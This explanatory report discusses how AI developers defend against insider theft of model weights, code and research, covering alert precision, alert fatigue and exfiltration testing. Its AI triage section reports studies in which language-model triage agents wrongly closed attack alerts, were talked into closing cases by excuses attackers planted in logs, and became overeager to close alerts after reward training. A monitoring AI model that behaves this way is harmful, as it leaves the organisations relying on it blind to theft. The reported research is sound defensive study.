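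Among the experts RAND consulted, some with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the money, but most from the intelligence community considered them essential against state attackers. The two groups may have been thinking of different attackers. A company worried mainly about careless or departing staff has little use for shielded walls, but banning phones in one small room could still be worth the inconvenience.

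The biggest drawback of these controls is that they restrict remote work. A company can't keep phones out of an employee's home, and the December photographs show why that matters. RAND limits remote work at levels 4 and 5 for the same reason. If a company applied those limits to everyone, it would lose staff who live far away or care for relatives. Keeping only the most valuable methods in an office room lets most engineers continue to work from home.

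### Altered copies that identify a leaker

A company can also give each reader a slightly different version of a document. If the text leaks, the differences show whose copy it came from. RAND calls this "deliberate misinformation", or a canary trap.

With two possible wordings in each of nine places, a company can make 512 versions of a document, enough to give each of 500 employees a different one. If the leaked passage includes only four of those places, the 16 possible combinations still let the company narrow the list to about 31 people. Unlike a mark on the screen, the differences in wording survive when a phone converts a photograph to text.

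Varying the wording of each reader's copy can help trace a leak, but the variations don't survive a summary, and two readers who compare their copies will see them. An invented codename or experiment is harder to remove because it can survive paraphrasing and may even turn up in what someone repeats from memory. But false technical details can mislead the company's own engineers, who might spend days and expensive computing time on a setting invented to catch a leaker.

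Altered copies therefore suit strategy memos and slides better than training recipes. They are especially impractical for shared code, because giving each engineer a different copy would cause conflicts every time they merged their changes.

### What people remember

An employee who remembers information leaves even less for a company to detect than one who photographs a screen. If an engineer reads about a training method at work and explains it to a new employer a month later, there is no transfer for software to block and nothing for exit screening to find.

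US law generally lets engineers take their general skills and experience from one job to the next, but it protects trade secrets even if the engineer memorised them rather than copied them. For example, it is general knowledge that removing duplicate training data helps, but the exact filters and proportions that a company found through months of private experiments may be a trade secret. Knowledge of which approaches failed is harder to classify, and researchers can hardly avoid using it when choosing what to try.

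Contracts can make the boundary clearer. The agreement the two sisters signed at Google, as quoted in the indictment, forbids former employees to "keep, recreate, or deliver" confidential information. The word "recreate" appears to cover writing down a document from memory. In Company 2's agreement, new staff also promised not to bring a previous employer's secrets with them. Such terms help honest people who are unsure what they may say and give a company better grounds to sue, but they don't help it detect a breach.

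Contracts also can't always keep a researcher away from a competitor. California, where many AI developers are based, voids most agreements that stop people from working for a rival. Federal trade-secret law doesn't let a court ban someone from a new job just because of what they know. Where the law permits, a company can keep a departing researcher on the payroll for some months without access to new work. This protects an idea that rivals will soon find anyway, but makes little difference to one that will stay valuable for years.

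Compartments limit what each person learns. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues intend that no single insider can obtain all of a company's insights. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They consider this particularly difficult in AI research because people often need to combine ideas from several areas. Compartments can't remove knowledge people already have. Someone who has moved through four teams in four years may have lost access to three teams' files but still remembers their methods.

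Participants in RAND's workshop ranked human sources as the highest-priority threat. They worried about both spies and staff who accidentally say too much. Training staff and reviewing their conference talks in advance can reduce such accidents at little cost. The stricter measures affect employees' private lives. Level 4 includes reviews of social media posts, rules on foreign travel and a duty to report certain relationships, and level 5 may add on-site living quarters. Researchers who find these rules intolerable may resign, and the company would then lose control over what they remember.

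## Measuring detection and handling alerts

DLP agents, proxies, repository logs and bandwidth monitors can produce thousands of alerts, and a security team has to decide which to act on. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of thefts that trigger an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that do. Precision, the share of alerts that correspond to actual thefts, depends on both the detector and how common theft is. If theft is rare, almost all of an accurate detector's alerts can be false.

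### 15 million transfers and five thefts

Suppose a company's software inspects 20 transfers a day from each of its 3,000 staff, 250 working days a year. Five of those 15 million transfers are thefts. The software detects 95 percent of thefts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless transfers.

true alerts = 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

false alerts = 15,000,000 × 0.001 = 15,000

precision = 4.75 ÷ 15,004.75 = 0.03 percent

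Analysts have to open almost 3,200 alerts for each theft they find. They get 60 alerts per working day, which take ten hours to check at ten minutes each. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, since even perfect detection would catch only one more theft every four years, on average, and leave the 15,000 false alerts a year. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 3 million.

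Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about software that detects break-ins. The base-rate fallacy means judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even software that detects every intrusion can wrongly flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alarms are real. Thefts in the DLP example are 60 times rarer than Axelsson's intrusions, so with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only 0.03 percent of alarms are real.

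### Narrowing the scope or requiring two signals

The company can limit alerts to its few most valuable assets. Suppose these account for 2 percent of transfers and three of the five thefts. It can also require a second signal, such as the sender having recently copied repositories that their team doesn't use. Suppose this signal appears in 90 percent of thefts and 1 percent of harmless transfers, independently of the first.

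| Rule | False alerts a year | Thefts detected | Alerts opened per theft found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, all transfers | 15,000 | 4.75 | 3,159 |
| One signal, valuable assets only | 300 | 2.85 | 106 |
| Two signals, all transfers | 150 | 4.3 | 36 |
| Two signals, valuable assets only | 3 | 2.6 | 2 |

The last rule produces about six alerts a year, nearly half of them real, but it misses almost half the thefts. Its narrow scope excludes two thefts and any new idea not yet on the list of valuable assets. The company should still log the other transfers so that investigators can search them later.

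The two signals may not be independent. For example, an engineer who changes teams copies unfamiliar repositories and also moves a lot of files. If a tenth of the first signal's false alerts also have the second, the rule for all transfers gives 1,500 false alerts instead of 150. The two-signal rule also misses every theft by someone who steals only their own team's code, because that person never copies an unfamiliar repository.

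Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested more elaborate combinations on a simulated company with 200 employees, modelled on what Google has published about its systems. The 26 types of attack included theft of model weights. In the basic method, each signal has a weight between 0 and 1 and raises the risk score of the person or device involved:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

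Two signals with weights of 0.5 and 0.6 give a risk of 0.8, which is above the alert level of 0.7. A signal counts for less if its rule fires often, and the risk halves every six hours.

Simple pattern rules detected 73 percent of the attacks but produced 4,640 false alerts a day. Combining signals from rules adjusted to the company detected 63 percent with 11 false alerts a day. Passing risk between linked people, devices and jobs raised detection to 71 percent with 19 false alerts a day.

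In the simulation, such combinations also missed some bulk copying that appeared in only one log, as when an account read a whole database table. At first, no method caught these cases without giving analysts too many alerts. Canale then added a normal range for each account, table and hour of the day, which caught 29 of the 39 cases. Slow thefts are also hard to catch, because the risk score falls between steps. Making the score fall more slowly increases false alerts, which went from about 10 a day to 120 when the half-life rose from 1 hour to 24.

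These are best-case figures because the simulated company logged everything. On attack types written after the rules were adjusted, the linked method's detection rate fell from 97 to 30 percent. On a real set of login records with no other logs to combine them with, the methods found the test attackers only once without exceeding ten false alerts a day.

Roelofs (2024) reports a far better result from a real company with more than 50,000 employees, where a model that combined weak signals found all 592 attacks with two false positives. But those 592 can include only attacks that somebody had identified, so we can infer little from the result about thefts that left no recognised trace.

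### What studies of real alerts have found

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, measured alerts in a working security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems. According to the summary in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), the SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01 percent corresponded to true attacks. The 0.03 percent in the DLP example is slightly optimistic by comparison.

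Another 49 percent of the alerts were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches activity that has a legitimate reason. In DLP, an employee sending a confidential contract to the company's law firm would cause a benign trigger. A list of approved recipients would prevent this alert, but better recognition of the contract wouldn't.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security operations centre (SOC) staff and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, five of them in the United Kingdom. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently gave false positives. The 99 percent in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, and most of those alarms were benign triggers. The researchers recruited participants through managers they could reach, so the sample isn't representative, and the study is better evidence of how analysts work than of how often their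 tools are wrong.

Analysts also misjudge some of the alerts they do read. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, showed 12 staff real alarms from their own centre. The staff judged 83 percent correctly but could rarely give a correct reason. If analysts recognised thefts at that rate, they would find 3.9 of the five in the DLP example instead of 4.75.

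Judging alerts is harder when few of them are real. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which two groups trained on different sets of alarms, then judged the same simulated alarms, of which 32 percent were real. The group trained on alarms that were 52 percent real found more of the threats and raised fewer false alarms than the group trained on alarms that were 12 percent real. Both training sets had a share of real alarms hundreds of times higher than in the DLP example, so the experiment may understate the effect of rarity.

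Industry surveys are the weakest evidence because they record opinions and often come from companies that sell products to fix the problem. Vectra AI, which sells detection software, surveyed 2,000 analysts and estimated that checking alerts by hand costs $3.3 billion a year in the United States. The same survey found that 90 percent of analysts thought their detection tools were effective, according to Security Magazine's *90% of SOC analysts believe current threat detection tools are effective* (2023).

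None of these studies measures the share of thefts that a commercial DLP product detects in a working company. They mostly concern break-ins, and published tests of the classifiers that recognise sensitive text and code rely on prepared files. A company can work out its false-positive rate from its alerts, since nearly all of them are false. To measure its detection rate, it has to stage thefts, because it has no count of the real ones that went unnoticed.

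### How alert fatigue develops

Alert fatigue usually starts with a shortage of time. In the DLP example, an analyst working eight hours a day can check 48 of the 60 alerts that arrive each day. The queue grows by 12 alerts a day and reaches 240 after 20 working days. An alert that joins the end of that queue waits five working days, so a theft that takes four would be over before the analyst checked the alert.

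The analyst can catch up by closing similar alerts together without reading each one. Alahmadi and colleagues point out that some centres encourage this by judging analysts on how many tickets they close. They also recount the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. New detection software detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that function off. Many centres do the same because they don't trust a tool that often raises false alarms to interrupt the business.

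Next, the team mutes the noisiest rules or adds exceptions to them, such as telling a rule to ignore a backup program. Each exception may be sensible by itself, but few people go back to remove them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 percent of exceptions were still in force after three years, and they lasted just as long when the rule was the collection's only one for a type of attack.

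Some exceptions are also much easier to abuse than others. A program without special rights could meet 64 percent of those that depended on a file's location, just by choosing the right file name. An exception for a protected system folder is safer because writing there requires administrator rights. The study covers public rules for detecting intrusions, and a company's private DLP rules may differ, but the incentives are the same, since adding an exception quiets an alert immediately, while removing one requires somebody to find out why it was there.

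| Sign of fatigue | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Growing queue | Age of the oldest unopened alert |
| Bulk closures | Alerts closed within seconds of one another with the same note |
| Muted rules | Rules that no longer respond to a test file |
| Widening exceptions | Exceptions added and removed each month |

If a company's software adjusts its rules automatically from analysts' decisions, and analysts are closing alerts in bulk, the software will learn to suppress alerts that nobody read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, finds no established, auditable way to automate these adjustments without gradually suppressing too much or letting attackers create blind spots. Until there is one, a person should approve each exception, and each exception should expire.

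### AI triage

Triage means checking a new alert and either closing it or passing it on for investigation. A language model can do this in seconds, so it could clear the queue in the DLP example. The danger is that nobody reviews the alerts it closes.

Canale gave two Google models the alerts from the simulated company, along with the events behind them. Gemini 4 cut false alerts from 32.7 a day to 3.3, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did the same for 17 of them.

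In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) let AI agents search the logs for evidence before deciding on each alert. They replayed four days of recorded activity and tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. All five designs used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

| Design | Attack alerts wrongly closed |
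|---|---|
| A few searches, then a decision | 40.4% |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 54.2% |
| The agent checks its own decision with further questions | 70.2% |
| Separate agents propose, challenge and judge | 3.1% |

The agents often took an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. One design closed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3 percent when they found at least one record. Asking the agent to review its own work reduced accuracy. In the third design in the table, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong.

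In the fourth design, which is the researchers' own, one agent must commit to a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third either decides or asks for more evidence. The system can close an alert only if it has found positive evidence that the alert is harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. Judging by the researchers' scores, it escalated only about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate, the 15,000 false alerts a year in the DLP example would fall to about 180.

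The test may have been too easy for that comparison. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every web-server error alert and closing the rest would have missed only 2 percent of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The test is better evidence of how the common designs fail than of how well the new one would handle data theft. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), another benchmark of language models, also mentions a lack of suitable false-alert data for such tests.

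Fixed rules can limit the damage from a model's mistakes. In the setup Canale recommends, alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, as do rare and severe signals. The model may close other alerts only if it reports a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulations, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. It still cut false alerts from 17.8 a day to 5.8. In three further simulations, however, it lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision.

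A thief may also try to mislead the model. Canale simulated attackers who put plausible excuses into the logged data and tried again after seeing each verdict. Within eight attempts, the smaller model closed 56 percent of the cases it had originally kept open. Gemini 4 closed 17 percent after one attempt, and three more attempts didn't raise the figure. The reason an employee types to dismiss a DLP warning is the same kind of data. A model can use it as a lead to check, but shouldn't close an alert because the excuse sounds reasonable.

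Training can make a model too eager to close alerts. Canale trained a small model with rewards for each decision:

| Decision | Harmless alert | Real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close | +1 | −1 |
| Send for review | 0 | +0.5 |

If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the average reward is (1 − p) − p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it for review, so closing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4. After training with these rewards, the model wrongly closed between 43 and 86 percent of attack alerts of unfamiliar types across six runs, compared with 36 percent before. Canale suggests that the rewards caused the increase but couldn't confirm it. A manager who judges analysts by how many tickets they close creates much the same incentive.

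### Testing each exit with harmless files

Control SC-7(10) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that US government agencies and many companies use, requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses. The control lists DLP, traffic analysis and penetration testing among the possible techniques, but doesn't specify how to design the tests.

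A company can start by making harmless files that resemble each type of asset. Random numbers in a standard format can stand in for weights, an invented program for source code, and an invented experiment for a research note. Each file needs the label and fingerprint a real one would have, plus a unique marker so that staff can find and delete every copy afterwards. The detection software must not have a rule for the marker, or the test will measure only that rule.

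Next, a senior manager approves in writing who will run the tests and which files they will send, on which dates and to which destinations. The company should own every destination so that nothing reaches an outsider. The analysts on duty shouldn't know the schedule, and some tests should run at night or on weekends.

| Exit | Harmless file | Result to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Capped link from the weight servers | 100 GB of random numbers | The cap holds, and staff cut off the transfer |
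| USB drive, phone or network share | Invented program | The laptop blocks the copy, and somebody contacts the user |
| Personal cloud or AI account | Invented note, as a document and as plain text | The service refuses the sign-in |
| Email or an approved website | Invented program and note | The proxy recognises the file and holds it |
| Code host | Dummy repositories, cloned in one evening | An automatic limit stops the cloning, and an analyst responds |
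| Screen | Invented note with a watermark | Investigators can read the watermark in the photograph |

For each attempt, testers record whether the company blocked it, when the software logged it, when a person first opened the alert, who acted and when that person closed the route. An alert that nobody opened counts as a failure even if the software worked correctly. With 0.5 TB a day of spare capacity, the 100 GB file takes nearly five hours to leave, which gives staff time to react.

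Tests can lead analysts to assume that anything odd is a test. A real test can also get out of control, as with the scanning that OpenAI's on-call staff allowed to continue. Analysts should treat every alert as real until a named contact confirms that the activity matches an approved test and stays within its limits.

A few successes don't prove a high detection rate. If the company detects all 20 attempts in a test, the true rate could still be as low as 86 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To support a claim of 95 percent, it would need to detect 59 attempts without a miss. Three file types and the six exits in the table give 18 combinations. Testing each combination once takes 36 hours of work at two hours per attempt, and 59 attempts take a little over three such rounds.

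The company should also change the files and methods between rounds. Canale's detectors did far worse on attacks that nobody had in mind when adjusting the rules, and a test that never changes can't reveal this weakness.

### Response time and the time a theft needs

An alert prevents a loss only if somebody acts before the transfer finishes:

share already taken = response time ÷ time the theft needs

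The next table applies this to the 2 TB model, with 0.5 TB a day of spare capacity under the cap, and to the 1 GB repository and 50 KB note at 1 TB a day.

| Theft | Time needed | Taken after 1 hour | Taken after 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 4 days | 1% | 17% |
| Model weights, compressed to 125 GB | 6 hours | 17% | All |
| Code repository | 86 seconds | All | All |
| Research note | 4 milliseconds | All | All |

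A response within an hour protects the weights whether or not the thief has compressed them, because only a small part of the file has left by then, and that part is of little use. A response the next morning is too late if the weights are compressed. For weights, the company therefore needs analysts on duty around the clock or a system that cuts off the link automatically.

Published response times are much longer. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI triage, cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. Bitdefender's *Every Hour SOCs Run, 15 Minutes Are Wasted on False Positives* cites a survey by the Ponemon Institute and the software company Devo, in which only 22 percent of companies resolved incidents within hours or days and about 42 percent took months or years. These figures don't show how fast an AI company would stop a theft of weights, as a timed test would, because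 they cover all sorts of incidents and resolving one takes longer than disconnecting a server.

No analyst can react within 86 seconds, so software has to hold suspicious code transfers before they leave. False positives are easier to tolerate when transfers are held this way, because the detector that gives one team 15,000 false alerts a year would interrupt each of the 3,000 employees only five times on average. If employees can release most held transfers themselves by giving a reason, analysts can concentrate on releases that involve the most valuable code or a person who has just given notice.

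A fast response can still limit the harm after code has left. The company can cut off the person's access, recover the laptop and search the logs for earlier transfers. In Linwei Ding's case, Google searched the logs for earlier transfers only after he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.
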